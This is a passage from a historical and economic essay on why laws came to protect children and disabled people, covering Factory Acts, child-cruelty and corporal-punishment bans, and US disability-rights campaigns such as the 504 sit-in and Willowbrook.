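Nardinelli argued that Britain's Factory Acts at most sped up a decline in child labour that had other causes. Factory inspectors counted 56,000 children under thirteen in textile mills in 1835, before they began to enforce the 1833 act, and 33,000 in 1838. The children's share of the workforce fell from 15.9% to 7.9%. In his view, however, this share had been falling since early in the century, as owners replaced water power with steam and families grew richer. Better spinning machines also needed fewer children. Inspectors won many convictions, but fines were small, and enforcement does not seem to have deterred many employers.

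Galbi also found an early decline. In a 1788 survey of 143 water-powered mills, two-thirds of the workers on powered machinery were described as children. In an 1835 survey of 982 mills, 43% of the workforce was under eighteen. The term "children" may not have covered the same ages in both surveys, but in Manchester, Stockport and Preston, where the age groups match, the share of under-eighteens also fell between the late 1810s and 1835. In Stockport it fell from 58% to 36%.

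Galbi attributes the decline in child labour to the mills having trained their own adult workforce. Factory work demanded punctuality and close attention to machines, and people who had not grown up with it were not very good at it. In two factory towns in 1818–19, half the workers had started before they were ten, and only 8% had started at twenty-one or older. As these children grew up, owners could hire experienced adults instead of more children. If he is right, part of the decline had nothing to do with law or conscience.

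The researchers You and Tertzakian doubt that numbers fell as far as the inspectors reported. They took the names of working children from age certificates and school registers at Quarry Bank and at the Strutt family's mills in Derbyshire, and looked for them in the 1851 census. The census had missed the jobs of about a third of these children. After correcting the cotton figures for this, they estimate that 58,000 children under thirteen worked in the textile industries of England and Wales in 1851, more than the inspectors had counted in 1835. At the Strutt mills, children's share of the workforce rose from 17.9% in 1838 to 22% in 1841 before dropping to 11.5% in 1844, and the largest fall in numbers came only after 1860.

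These were two unusually large firms, which could afford to run schools and organise relays of children. The census totals for the textile industries are also only roughly comparable with the inspectors' figures, because they can include children who worked at home, whom factory inspectors did not count. But the factory records are good evidence that the early acts did not stop large mills from using young children after 1833. You and Tertzakian think their findings make it unlikely that Parliament was merely responding to a decline already under way, though their records begin only in 1838.

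The acts also changed the daily routine of children who kept working, which a count of working children does not show. A nine-year-old at Quarry Bank in 1851 was still a mill worker, but by law he worked six and a half hours and then went to school, whereas twenty years earlier he could have worked twelve hours.

The best-known test for the United States is economist Carolyn Moehling's *State Child Labor Laws and the Decline of Child Labor* (1999). Using the censuses of 1880, 1900 and 1910, she compared thirteen-year-olds, who were barred from factory work in states with an age limit of fourteen, with fourteen-year-olds, who were old enough to do it. Suppose, for example, that after some states adopt the limit, the share of thirteen-year-olds at work there falls by 8 percentage points and the share of fourteen-year-olds by 6. The law can explain at most the 2-point difference. If the share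 also falls by 1 point more for thirteen-year-olds than for fourteen-year-olds in states without a limit, the law can explain only 1 point. Moehling found that the actual effect was small and concluded that age limits contributed little to the long decline in child labour.

Doepke and Zilibotti object that such tests can miss much of a law's effect. If a ban passes only when families are already sending fewer children to work, the decline will look much the same before and after the ban, even if the decline would have stopped without it. In their simulation, the ban accounts for four-fifths of the total decline in child labour. That figure depends on numbers they chose, so it shows only that a law could have had a large effect that isn't clearly visible in Moehling's data.

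Newer evidence is more favourable to the laws. Moehling had to use small samples of census records, whereas Russo and Feigenbaum (2020), in *Regulating Child Labor*, used complete records from 1880 to 1930. They found large effects, above all in big cities and among children whose parents were immigrants or worked in manufacturing. One would expect this pattern from a factory law that inspectors enforced. Another version of the paper, *The Effect of Child Labor Laws on Child Labor*, reports that the laws had little effect on whether African American children worked.

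Schooling laws also seem to have worked, though modestly. Lleras-Muney, in *Were Compulsory Attendance and Child Labor Laws Effective?*, studied Americans who were fourteen between 1915 and 1939 and found that each extra year of school the law required raised the education they completed by about 5%. The economists Robert Margo and Aldrich Finegan found that in 1900 compulsory schooling clearly raised attendance only in states that also restricted child labour.

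Federal law came too late to cause most of the decline in child labour. The share of American boys aged ten to fifteen who worked fell from 32.5% in 1880 to 26.1% in 1900 and 6.4% in 1930, and Congress did not pass a lasting ban until 1938. State laws could have caused some of the rapid fall after 1900, but not all of it, since most working boys were on farms, which the laws hardly covered. Child labour probably began to decline for economic reasons, and laws then reduced it further in the places inspectors visited. NCpedia gives a similar account of North Carolina's cotton mills, where child labour began to decline without legislation and laws later effectively ended it.

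### Concern came first and wages later

The ally account fits the later laws best. By the 1870s British unions were strong, many working men could vote and fewer families depended on their children's wages. In 1938, American unions wanted jobs for unemployed adults. The account fits the acts of 1802 and 1833 less well. The 1802 act covered pauper apprentices, who had no parents to speak for them, and the 1833 act let children work in relays, so adults could work as long as before. Some people with power must have cared about what was happening to the children, although fear of fever and rivalry between mill owners may also have helped the acts pass.

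Concern for children had limits, though. In both Britain and the United States, they received the least protection where powerful people would have had to pay for it themselves. You and Tertzakian calculate that even with their correction, only 10% of working children aged eight to twelve in 1851 were in the cotton industry, which had the strictest laws. Far more worked on farms. Landowners dominated Parliament, and they regulated mills decades before their own farms. One defence is that most people thought farm work healthier than factory work, and that farm children are harder to inspect. But Congress also largely exempted farms in 1938, when most working children were on them and farmers had many votes.

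Laws that served adults could still be good for children, but a ban on child labour also took away children's earnings, which were almost the only thing they had to bargain with. A later study by Moehling, summarised by Whaples, found that American parents in 1917–19 spent more on children's clothes when the children earned more. A twelve-year-old who left the mill for school probably had better prospects but less say at home in the meantime.

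### Children still at work

Child labour is work that is harmful to children or that they are too young to do. The International Labour Organization and UNICEF estimated in 2025 that 138 million children were in child labour in 2024, down from 160 million in 2020 and 246 million in 2000. About 54 million of the 138 million did hazardous work. About 61% of children in child labour work in agriculture, and more than 60% live in sub-Saharan Africa. Most of the countries where they live already have a minimum working age.

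The conflict in Doepke and Zilibotti's model still affects whether anyone enforces child-labour laws. They cite the political scientist Myron Weiner, who found in 1991 that even India's trade unions did not press for restrictions, because poor workers with large families would have resented such limits. They also warn that a ban can leave everyone worse off, including the children, if schools cost too much or if children move from paid work to work at home.

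Governments can make up for some of the lost wages. Mexico's Oportunidades programme (originally Progresa) paid poor mothers on condition that their children attended school regularly. The economists Emmanuel Skoufias and Susan Parker found in 2001 that the programme reduced children's paid work. In the table's units, a family with two working children would need a payment of 1 to be as well off under a ban as before it, and a family with four would need 5.

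## Why the law came to protect children from their own parents

Laws against cruelty at home are a clearer test of motive than child-labour laws. Adult mill workers may earn more when children leave the mill, but nobody's wages rise when a father stops beating his son. Cruelty laws also restrain parents and guardians, who are normally a child's best allies. If powerless people gained protection only through relatives who have a stake in them, a child endangered by those relatives would get none. Most British fathers had the vote by the 1880s and could use it to oppose such a law, while children had no vote.

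The test is imperfect because most parents are never brutal, so a law against brutality exposes them to little more than the risk of a mistaken accusation. But some of these laws also limited children's work, which affected family income.

### Mary Ellen Wilson and the first society

In 1873 Etta Wheeler, a Methodist who worked with the poor in New York, heard that a woman in a Hell's Kitchen tenement was beating a little girl. Mary Ellen Wilson was about nine and had no family to help her. According to *Mary Ellen McCormack and the Early Case*, from the Historical Society of the New York Courts, her father had died in the Civil War and her mother had stopped visiting or paying for her care. The city's charities department then took her in, and a couple adopted her. The husband soon died, and his widow, who became Mary Connolly when she remarried, whipped the girl almost every day.

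The police told Wheeler that they needed a court order, and charities willing to take the girl had no legal way to get her. Wheeler went to Henry Bergh, who had founded the American Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals. According to Crawford's *The Child Whose Abuse Touched the Conscience of America*, she tried him after someone remarked that the girl was surely "a little animal". Bergh's lawyer, Elbridge Gerry, used an obscure section of the habeas corpus statute rather than animal law. The section allowed a judge to send for anyone held illegally and in danger of irreparable harm. A jury convicted Connolly of assault, and she got a year's hard labour. Beating a child this badly was evidently already a crime, but nobody had the job of finding such children and taking them away.

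Wheeler had nothing to gain, and she arranged for her own mother and sister to raise the girl. Bergh's motives are less clear. Bunk's *Origins of Child Protection* reports that Bergh had ignored or resisted earlier appeals to help children, that the press had attacked him for it, and that even in 1874 he insisted he was not acting for his society. He may have wanted to protect his reputation. But newspapers could shame him only because their readers already thought that somebody should help beaten children.

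In December 1874 Bergh and Gerry founded the New York Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Children, the first of its kind in America. Philanthropists paid for much of its work, and it investigated over 300 cases in its first year. When Gerry proposed a state law to punish wrongs to children, the *New York World* warned that it would let Bergh "break into the garrets of the poor" and take children away on suspicion of spanking. The law passed in 1876.

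### Britain's act of 1889

Thomas Agnew of Liverpool came across the New York society on a business trip in 1881 and founded one at home two years later. Benjamin Waugh, a Congregationalist minister, helped start another in London in 1884 and directed it for 11 years without a salary. The London society wanted a law, and the Liberal MP A. J. Mundella introduced its bill. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, he told the Commons in 1889 that he wanted to give children "almost the same protection" as domestic animals. Parliament had passed its first law against cruelty to cattle and horses in 1822.

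Under the act of 1889, anyone who cruelly treated or neglected a boy under 14 or a girl under 16 in their care could go to prison for up to two years. Magistrates could have a house searched if they suspected cruelty. A court could also place the child with a relative or someone else and make the parents pay for the child's keep.

The Attorney General, Sir Richard Webster, supported the bill but amended it to protect parents' legitimate control and children's reasonable earnings. The bill's most persistent critic was John Kelly, who said he represented costermongers (street sellers). They needed a boy to mind the donkey or a girl to call out to customers, and Kelly reminded MPs that "they have votes". If the leverage account is right, those votes should have helped the costermongers, and they may have done so on working hours. Hansard records that Webster proposed letting children sell in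 the street until ten instead of nine on summer evenings, and in later debates MPs treated ten as the limit.

Kelly did much worse on the question of cruelty itself, when he supported an amendment to stop courts from forcing a wife to give evidence against her husband. Mundella replied that the law could already compel her to testify in some disputes over her own property, so it would be odd to protect her child less well. The amendment lost by 191 votes to 13, according to Hansard. MPs were more willing to override a father's authority over his home than to interfere with his income.

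They also had a narrow idea of cruelty. During the same debate, one MP objected to prosecuting young children for perjury and suggested that a child who lied should have "a good whipping" instead. The act left parents' right to punish their children intact. Parliament widened it in 1894, and Webster, who had trimmed the earlier bill, introduced the new one. The Spectator took his involvement as a guarantee that the bill was sound. Five years of experience with the act had probably reassured people who had feared for respectable parents.

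### The Geneva Declaration and the 1989 Convention

In 1919 the police arrested Eglantyne Jebb in London for handing out leaflets about starving Austrian children. The Allies had kept up their blockade after the armistice, and food was desperately short in Vienna. That year she and her sister, Dorothy Buxton, founded the Save the Children Fund, at first mainly to feed children in countries Britain had just fought. Jebb had no children, and her biographer Clare Mulley says she did not much enjoy their company.

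Jebb then drafted a five-point declaration of what adults owe to children "beyond and above all considerations of race, nationality or creed". It called on them to feed the hungry child, nurse the sick one and shelter the orphan, and to help children first in a disaster. The League of Nations adopted it in Geneva in 1924. The declaration was not enforceable, so governments' votes for it are weak evidence that they cared about children. Donations to Jebb are better evidence of concern, because they fed children who might grow up to fight Britain again. Some donors may have feared that hunger would spread communism, but Jebb appealed mainly to pity.

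Poland proposed a binding treaty in 1978, and after ten years of drafting the United Nations adopted the Convention on the Rights of the Child in 1989. Unlike the Geneva Declaration, which listed duties of adults, the Convention gives children rights. Under Article 12, they have a right to a say in decisions that affect them. Article 19 requires governments to protect children from violence by their parents, though Article 5 also requires governments to respect parents' responsibilities. Governments must report to a UN committee, which can criticise but not punish them.

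Joining is therefore easy, and almost every government has joined. Straight Arrow News' *Illinois bans corporal punishment in all schools, including private institutions* notes that the United States is the only country that has not ratified the Convention. American opponents have often said that it would weaken parents' authority, and where enough voters believe this, even a treaty with little force can fail to be ratified.

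### Bans on corporal punishment

A ban on all hitting of children affects far more parents than a law against brutality. Sweden passed the first such ban in 1979, by 259 votes to 6, after a government commission on children's rights recommended it. The ban carried no penalty of its own. The government explained it in a leaflet for families and on milk cartons. Some parents from a Protestant free church complained to the European Commission of Human Rights, which rejected their case in 1982.

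By August 2026, 70 states had fully banned corporal punishment of children, according to End Corporal Punishment, an organisation that promotes and tracks such bans. It counts a ban as full only if parents have no legal defence, such as a right to give "reasonable" punishment. The 70 are about a third of all states but have only 15% of the world's children, because they do not include India, China, the United States and other large countries.

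Several poor countries are on the list, including South Sudan, Guinea and Laos. This counts against Buchanan and Powell's view that inclusive morality is a luxury good, unless the bans take very few resources, as many do. Switzerland, for example, amended its Civil Code from July 2026 to make corporal punishment incompatible with good parenting, but Le News' *Switzerland enshrines children's right to a violence-free upbringing* (2026) reports that the change created no new criminal offence. Switzerland had already dropped the legal concept of permitted punishment in 1978, according to Mondo's *Šamari i udarci zvanično postaju prošlost*.

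Governments have been much more willing to stop teachers from hitting children than to stop parents. End Corporal Punishment lists 62 states without a full ban in schools, which leaves nearly 140 with one, about twice as many as have banned corporal punishment everywhere. This fits the ally account, since parents will defend a child against a teacher. In Tanzania, where teachers could legally give a pupil four strokes of the cane, a boy died in 2025 after a beating in class. The country banned corporal punishment in schools in November 2026, after a parent went to court over the boy's death, according to allAfrica's *Tanzanie*. A school ban is more popular, but it is also easier to enforce, because governments employ teachers and can sack them.

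### Do the bans change what parents do?

Attitudes in Sweden were changing well before the ban. In polls, 53% of Swedes supported corporal punishment in 1965, 35% in 1971 and 11% in 1994. Support fell by about 3 percentage points a year before 1971 and 1 point a year afterwards. The criminologist Julian Roberts argued in 2000 that the law had followed public opinion more than it had led it. The ban could still have had an effect despite the slower decline, because the people who still approved of smacking by then were probably the hardest to persuade.

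Comparisons between countries have a similar problem. *Parental Use of Corporal Punishment in Europe* surveyed 4,957 parents in six countries about how often they hit, spanked or slapped a child who misbehaved.

| Country | Law at the time | Parents who reported doing so frequently |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Ban | 3.0% |
| Germany | Ban | 3.4% |
| Bulgaria | Ban | 9.1% |
| Romania | Ban | 9.3% |
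| Turkey | No ban | 11.6% |
| Lithuania | No ban | 12.7% |

After allowing for the parents' age, education and unemployment, the odds of frequent punishment were about 1.7 times as high where it was legal, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.37 to 2.21. But Bulgaria and Romania, which had bans, had figures closer to those of Turkey and Lithuania than to those of Germany and the Netherlands, so something other than the law evidently matters a great deal. Parents may also be less willing to admit to hitting a child where doing so is illegal.

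Asking the children avoids that difficulty. In Croatia, which banned corporal punishment in 1999, *Gendered Attitudes Toward Corporal Punishment* cites a survey in which 56.1% of eleven-year-olds and 72.3% of sixteen-year-olds said they had been physically punished at some time. Physical punishment can clearly remain common after a ban. In Finland, which passed its ban in 1983, Karin Österman and colleagues asked 4,609 people aged 15 to 80 how their parents had punished them. Those born after the ban reported much less slapping and beating. The result is encouraging, but some of the memories were very old, and Finnish parents might have become gentler without the law.

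According to WHO's *Corporal punishment of children and health* (2026), bans do not always reduce hitting immediately, and reported rates sometimes rise because people become more aware of it. Most plausibly, a ban usually passes after many parents have stopped hitting their children, and then makes hitting harder for the rest to defend. In Doepke and Zilibotti's account, child-labour bans similarly pass after most families have stopped needing their children's wages.

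*Smacking children could lead to lower GCSE grades, study suggests*, published by MyJoyOnline, describes a British study which found that better-educated mothers were less likely to use physical punishment. For these mothers, a ban mainly restricts other people. Scotland banned smacking in 2020 and Wales in 2022, but the government in England has said it has no plans to follow. Opponents there say a ban could criminalise ordinary parents.

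### Order, recruits, class and religion

Many nineteenth-century reformers feared that neglected children would become criminals. Charles Loring Brace, who founded New York's Children's Aid Society, called his 1872 book *The Dangerous Classes of New York*. This fear helps to explain why the act of 1889 also punished adults who sent children out to beg. It does not explain Mary Ellen's rescue well, because she was no danger to public order. She had been locked in a bedroom, and she told the court that she could not remember ever having been in the street.

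Governments' desire for healthy soldiers and workers helps explain some later child welfare laws, but it does not explain the cruelty act well. During the Boer War of 1899–1902, the British army had to reject many unfit volunteers, and in the following years Parliament provided for school meals and medical inspections. The cruelty act had passed ten years before the war began. This desire explains Jebb's work even less well, because the children she fed would grow up to be another country's soldiers and workers.

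The charge that these laws were a way for the rich to control the poor is stronger. Inspectors spent most of their time in poor homes. Mundella told MPs that some of the worst cases were among the middle classes and the wealthy, but the Commons then missed a chance to treat rich offenders more severely. The bill allowed a fine of up to £200 for someone who stood to gain money from the death of the child they had ill-treated. One MP pointed out that this would not deter a person who had insured a child for £2,000. The Commons rejected an amendment to let courts take the whole sum by 135 votes to 78, partly because some members thought heavy penalties would lead to fewer convictions.

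Poor families were targets of these laws, but they also sought protection themselves. The historian Linda Gordon read the case records of Boston's child-protection agencies from 1880 to 1960 and found that mothers, and sometimes children, often asked for help against violent men, though they did not always get the kind of help they wanted. They would have asked less often if the agencies had only policed the poor.

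Religion inspired people on both sides. Wheeler and Waugh were devout, but so were the Swedish parents who went to Strasbourg. In Northern Ireland, where a proposed ban recently failed, The Christian Institute's *NI avoids criminalising ‘reasonable parenting decisions’* argues that a ban would deprive vulnerable children of the care they need. Faith can explain why someone gives up a salary to run a campaign, but not why the campaigns began when they did, since Christians had read the same Bible for centuries without founding a society to rescue beaten children.

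### The priceless child

In *Pricing the Priceless Child* (1985), the sociologist Viviana Zelizer argues that between about 1870 and 1930 American children lost their economic value as they left work for school, and gained sentimental value. Parents came to regard children as priceless even though they earned nothing and cost a good deal.

Much of her evidence comes from what people paid. In the 1870s a mother who could not keep her baby might pay someone about $10 to take it. By the 1930s some couples were paying $1,000 or more to adopt one. In 1896 a Georgia court limited compensation for the parents of a two-year-old killed by a railway to burial costs, because he was too young to earn anything. In 1979 a New York jury awarded $750,000 to the parents of a three-year-old who had died after a visit to a dental clinic.

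Zelizer's account explains well why resistance to child protection weakened, since parents who don't need a child's wages lose less when the state interferes. It explains less well why strangers took up the cause, because a mother's feeling that her own son is priceless (A in the accounting rule) doesn't protect a neighbor's son whose mother doesn't feel that way about him. Zelizer also describes a wider feeling that every child is precious, shown for example in the public mourning for children killed by cars. This wider feeling belongs under W.

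Her account also fits the timing poorly if applied to Britain. Costermongers still needed their children's earnings in 1889, so the law reached such families before the change in values did. The reformers mostly came from comfortable homes where children had long gone to school instead of work. They were applying their own idea of childhood to other people's children, which is partly what their critics meant by class control. The reformers were still concerned for the children, whatever the parents thought of it.

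### Every adult was once a child

Every legislator who voted on these laws had been a child, whereas few had been disabled. Adults may protect children because they remember being small and at someone's mercy.

Remembering childhood gives a selfish adult no reason to insure against its risks, because no adult will be a child again. Adults had also been children in all the centuries when no law protected a child from its father, so that experience cannot by itself explain why the laws came when they did. Although British lawmakers had all been children, they protected cattle and horses 67 years before they protected children. One likely reason is that the law on animals mainly restrained drovers and carters, while a law on children threatened the authority that most MPs had in their own homes.

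Remembering childhood can also make people less sympathetic. WHO lists having been physically punished as a child among the main risk factors for parents hitting their own children. Kelly read the Commons a letter from a woman of 31 who had started selling newspapers when she was about ten, sometimes setting out at half past five in the morning. She remembered standing outside her family's cottage on Saturday evenings, proud that her earnings had made it their home, and she did not want Parliament to stop other children from doing the same work.

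Shared experience probably matters more once people have begun to question how they were brought up. Children who survive a violent home can, as adults, vote, write memoirs and tell a parliamentary committee what happened to them. Their evidence can help other children, though it comes too late to help them. People with profound intellectual disabilities cannot give such evidence at any age.

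## Whether disabled people won protection by pressure or by sympathy

Adults with physical or sensory disabilities can give such evidence, vote, sue and stage sit-ins in government offices, and in the United States they did all of these things in the 1970s and 1980s. In the same years, parents, journalists and lawyers won schooling for children with severe intellectual disabilities and got thousands of people out of institutions. Both campaigns took place in the same country and under the same courts, so comparing them is a fairly good test of how much leverage mattered.

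### Veterans

Governments had practical reasons to look after men disabled in war. Veterans had votes and organisations, and future recruits would notice how the state treated them. In January 1919, amid revolution in Berlin, the German government ordered large employers to take on severely disabled people, most of them veterans. The United States began retraining disabled soldiers in 1918 and disabled civilians two years later. According to the sociologist Pettinicchio in *Politics of Empowerment*, the small circle of congressmen, officials and charities that ran American disability policy for decades began with this extension to civilians. Some of its members felt a duty to the unfortunate, and some wanted a more productive workforce.

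Britain's Disabled Persons (Employment) Act of 1944 required firms with at least twenty workers to fill 3% of their jobs with registered disabled people. It covered civilians as well as veterans, but only if officials thought they could hold a job. In the fifty years before Parliament replaced it, governments brought roughly ten prosecutions under it. The view that disabled people won protection through leverage explains this history well. Soldiers and potential workers came first, people who could neither fight nor work got nothing from it, and officials lost interest in enforcement once the veterans had settled down.

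### A right that nobody had demanded

Section 504 of the American Rehabilitation Act of 1973 is harder for the leverage account to explain. It barred any programme that received federal money from excluding or discriminating against an "otherwise qualified" person solely because of a disability. According to Pettinicchio, no pressure group or constituency had asked Congress for it. President Nixon vetoed the act twice over the cost of its training programmes, not over Section 504. Pettinicchio (2013) studied congressional hearings, bills and laws over several decades and concluded that neither protest nor a change in public opinion had put disability rights on the agenda.

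The legislators had their own motives. Pettinicchio mentions ambition, moral conviction and personal ties. Senator Hubert Humphrey had a granddaughter with Down syndrome, and Senator Bob Dole had lost the use of his right arm in the Second World War. Under the accounting rule, these motives belong under A and W. They were enough because C seemed close to zero, as nobody had yet worked out what the section would require.

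The government then had to write rules defining discrimination. One court had decided that a bus driver treated a wheelchair user fairly if he stopped and opened the doors. Once officials drafted rules that would require ramps and lifts, hospitals, universities and state governments began to object. Boundary Stones' *We Want 504* (2021) adds that federal contractors, worried about the cost of rebuilding, used their influence to delay the rules. Four years after the act passed, no health secretary had signed them.

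### The occupation of 1977

Jimmy Carter had promised during his campaign to act on Section 504. His health secretary, Joseph Califano, instead had a task force with no disabled members study the rules. Kitty Cone, who helped organise the protest that followed, wrote that leaks from the department showed it was weakening the rules. One proposal would have let the universities in an area share the duty to be accessible, so a student in a wheelchair might have had to take history at one campus and chemistry at another.

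A national coalition of disabled people's organisations demanded that the department issue the original rules by 4 April 1977. The next day protesters went to the department's offices in ten cities. According to the Independent Living Institute, the department let no one bring food or medicine into the Washington office, and the protesters there left after 28 hours. In San Francisco, as Cone recalls in *Short History of the 504 Sit-in*, more than a hundred people stayed for 26 days. Officials turned off the hot water and the outgoing telephone lines, so deaf protesters signed messages through the windows to people in the street.

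Occupying part of one regional office could hardly halt the federal government, so the protesters' leverage came mainly from what it would take to remove them. Police would have had to carry people out of their wheelchairs in front of television cameras, and some protesters might have died without their medicines or attendants. The protesters could also withhold political support. Judy Heumann, a protest leader, says in a news recording in Iman (1997), *We Shall Not be Moved*, that many of them had worked hard to elect Carter and felt that he was throwing them away. A group that travelled to Washington followed Carter to church and held vigils outside Califano's house. Both men began leaving by back doors, which was awkward for an administration that advertised its openness.

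They also gained leverage from allies. A machinists' union hired a lorry with a lift to carry them around Washington, the Black Panther Party brought meals, and two congressmen held a hearing inside the occupied building. Cone thinks this range of support made it harder for the government to use force.

On the first day of the occupation, Califano told protesters that he would sign a set of rules by early May. He signed on 28 April, so the occupation can have brought the signing forward by only a few days. It probably had more effect on the content of the rules. The department had been considering about twenty changes, but Cone, who is hardly a neutral witness, reports that the final rules were almost the same as the original ones. She also describes a likely turning point, when Senator Alan Cranston, who had been supporting the administration, put its objections to the protesters one at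 a time. Their answers changed his mind, so persuasion played a part as well as pressure, although Cranston must have known that Californian voters were watching.

Cone says the government never enforced Section 504 as it should have. Public transport authorities fought the rules that applied to them, and a federal court overturned those rules. The protesters had won the general principle, but they did worse where applying it was expensive for a well-organised opponent.

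### The Americans with Disabilities Act

The Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 (ADA) extended the ban on discrimination to private employers, shops and restaurants. Disabled people had kept up the pressure in the years before it passed. They blocked buses that had no lifts, and in 1988 deaf students shut down Gallaudet University until it appointed its first deaf president. In March 1990, while the bill was stuck in House committees, about sixty people left their wheelchairs and crawled up the steps of the Capitol. Police arrested more than a hundred protesters inside the building the next day. The House passed the bill in May by 403 votes to 20.

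The crawl up the steps is the most famous event in the campaign, but it cannot explain why most politicians supported the bill, because the Senate had passed it six months earlier by 76 votes to 8 and President George H. W. Bush already backed it. The desire to win disabled people's votes may explain more of that support. The act put the number of disabled Americans at 43 million, and the pollster Louis Harris believed that disabled voters had supplied a good part of Bush's winning margin in 1988. Some of the bill's sponsors also had a personal stake in it. Representative Tony Coelho had epilepsy, and Senator Tom Harkin's brother was deaf.

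Employers won concessions that kept the cost down. Firms with fewer than fifteen workers are exempt from the employment rules, others need not make changes that would cause "undue hardship", and owners of existing shops have to remove only barriers that are easy to remove.

The campaigners also used their leverage for people who had less of it. The House voted to let restaurants move workers with HIV out of food-handling jobs, a measure that fear of AIDS made popular. Disability organisations said they would rather lose the bill than accept the change, and negotiators removed it. Cone writes that many of the occupiers in 1977 had also felt they were acting for the hundreds of thousands of people in institutions who could not join them.

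### Parents go to court

In 1970 a Pennsylvania school could turn away a child who had not reached a mental age of five, and could permanently excuse any child whom a psychologist judged unable to benefit from school. Photographs of Pennhurst, a state institution near Philadelphia, persuaded most leaders of the Pennsylvania Association for Retarded Children (PARC), a parents' group, to sue. But according to the Minnesota Governor's Council on Developmental Disabilities' *The Threads that Came Together in the Pennhurst Case*, some leaders thought it wrong to sue the officials on whom their families depended for services, and several resigned. Parents of severely disabled children had much to lose if officials took offence. Their lawyer, Thomas Gilhool, also had a stake, because his brother had lived at Pennhurst.

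In *Pennsylvania Ass'n, Retard. Child. v. Commonwealth of Pa* (1971), a case in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania, the state gave in after one day of evidence. Experts had testified that every child with an intellectual disability could benefit from education, that most could become self-sufficient and that the rest could learn some self-care. This was partly the argument that children are an investment, but the settlement went further than financial returns would justify. The state agreed to give every such child aged six to twenty-one, including those who would never earn anything, a free education suited to his or her capacities, in an ordinary class where possible.

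The Mills case in Washington, DC, tested whether a city could deny disabled children schooling because it lacked the money. The seven children who sued were all black and poor. The first, twelve-year-old Peter Mills, was a ward of the city and lived in a children's home. His school had excluded him as a "behavior problem". City officials admitted that 12,340 disabled children would get no schooling that year. They argued that they could not provide it unless Congress gave them millions of dollars or they took the money from other pupils.

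In *Mills v. Board of Education of District of Columbia* (1972), federal district judge Joseph Waddy accepted that money might be short but ruled that disabled children could not bear more of the shortage than others. Suppose a school district has $1 million for 1,000 children, fifty of whom are disabled and need three times as much as the others. If it excludes the fifty, it can spend $1,053 on each of the rest. If it admits them and funds everyone in proportion to need, it can spend $2,727 on each disabled child and $909 on each of the others, a cut of about 14%. Waddy did not require that exact division, but he did forbid excluding any child entirely. Without new money, schools would have to spend less on other children, whose parents could vote.

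The school board repeatedly missed deadlines, and Waddy threatened to appoint an outsider to carry out his order. Peter Mills had no parent able to fight for him. Lawyers unrelated to him brought the case, as the subject-centred account would predict. He also benefited from suing alongside children whose mothers had been pressing the schools for years.

In 1975 Congress turned these rulings into a national law, the Education for All Handicapped Children Act. It found that a million disabled children were entirely shut out of school. The act promised each disabled child a free education and a written plan, and let parents challenge the plan at a hearing. The House passed it by 404 votes to 7. Congress undertook to pay, for each disabled child, up to 40% of the average cost of educating a pupil, but it has never come close, and in recent years it has paid less than 15%. States and local taxpayers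 have paid most of the bill. Congressmen therefore gave up little by voting for the act, and they got the credit for an education that school boards had to provide.

Schooling also kept children out of institutions. Gilhool recalls that 15,000 school-age children entered them in 1970 and 1,500 in 1978. These figures come from a lawyer who helped bring about the change, but the decline is believable because parents can more easily keep a child at home if the child is at school all day.

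### Willowbrook

Willowbrook was a state institution on Staten Island, New York, for people with intellectual disabilities. It held thousands more people than it was built for. After funding cuts, it had so few attendants that residents lay naked on the floors of crowded wards. Reporters on a local paper had already described these conditions. Then, according to Access Press, a doctor whom Willowbrook had fired for speaking out contacted the television journalist Geraldo Rivera. In January 1972 Rivera brought a camera crew onto the wards. Parents had also been protesting, and in March a group of them sued the state with the help of civil liberties and legal aid lawyers.

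Judge Orrin Judd held that residents had at least a right to protection from harm, though he did not accept that they had a constitutional right to treatment. According to Disability Justice's *The Closing of Willowbrook*, one possible basis for this right was that the state could not irrationally treat innocent people worse than prisoners. Judd banned seclusion and ordered the state to hire more staff. In 1975 New York agreed to cut the number of residents, which had been more than 5,000 at the time of the lawsuit, to 250 within six years and to move the rest into small homes.

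New York's taxpayers bore most of the cost, and the state tried to limit it. In 1980 the legislature refused to pay for the panel that was monitoring the agreement. The lawsuit, *New York State Ass'n for Retarded Children v. Carey*, returned to court in 1982. The residents' lawyers accused the state of breaking the agreement, and the state asked to change it. An appeals court then let New York put some former residents in homes of up to fifty beds, although the agreement had set a limit of fifteen. Willowbrook closed in 1987.

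The 1972 television pictures horrified people who had no relatives at Willowbrook, and many of them wanted the state to act. But earlier outrage had faded, and little had changed after Senator Robert Kennedy visited in 1965 and compared the place to a snake pit. This time, parents and lawyers got a court order, which stayed in force after the news coverage ended.

### Why the movement objects to charity

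Willowbrook grew out of a system that began with schooling, not out of hatred for its residents. The first American schools for children with intellectual disabilities, founded around 1850, were meant to train them for a few years and send them home. But families and towns came to rely on the schools to house people, and superintendents found they could keep costs down by making residents work without pay. By 1900, people stayed in most of these schools until they died.

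Disabled activists conclude from this that care without rights turns into custody. A person who receives care as a gift has no say in what it consists of, and the giver has reasons to choose whatever is convenient. A locked ward relieves relatives, provides jobs and keeps its residents out of sight. If the food gets worse, the residents cannot go elsewhere. Pettinicchio notes that officials and charities measured their success by how many clients they reached, which gave them little reason to ask whether the clients would have preferred something else.

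The philosopher Beaudry, in *The Disabled Contract*, calls this a "rotten" social contract. Disabled people put up with exclusion, and in return others meet their basic needs. This charity is the first expense cut in hard times, and the people responsible for enforcing the deal save money by breaking it. Beaudry offers the contract as a thought experiment and does not test it against historical data, but the underfunding at Willowbrook fits it closely.

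The objection is that sympathy is not enough, though without it few people would have watched Rivera's film to the end. Congressman Jim Wright said in 1975 that emotion and sympathy do little for a man in a wheelchair trying to get into his post office. The man needs a ramp, and a legal right to one if the postmaster doesn't want to build it.

Rights protect people less fully if they will never be able to complain themselves, because someone else must care enough to use those rights for them. The legal scholar Judith Mosoff, whom Beaudry cites, looked at decided complaints under Canadian human rights law and found that few concerned people with severe disabilities. The argument against relying on charity is therefore weaker for people with profound intellectual disabilities, who need both rights and sympathetic allies, than for people who can go to court themselves.

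### The 2006 Convention

In 2001 the United Nations set up a committee, at Mexico's suggestion, to draft a treaty on disability. Three years later a working group of 27 governments, twelve non-governmental organisations and one national human rights body produced the first full draft. Disabled people ran several of those organisations and insisted on "nothing about us without us". The General Assembly adopted the Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities in 2006, and about 190 countries have since joined.

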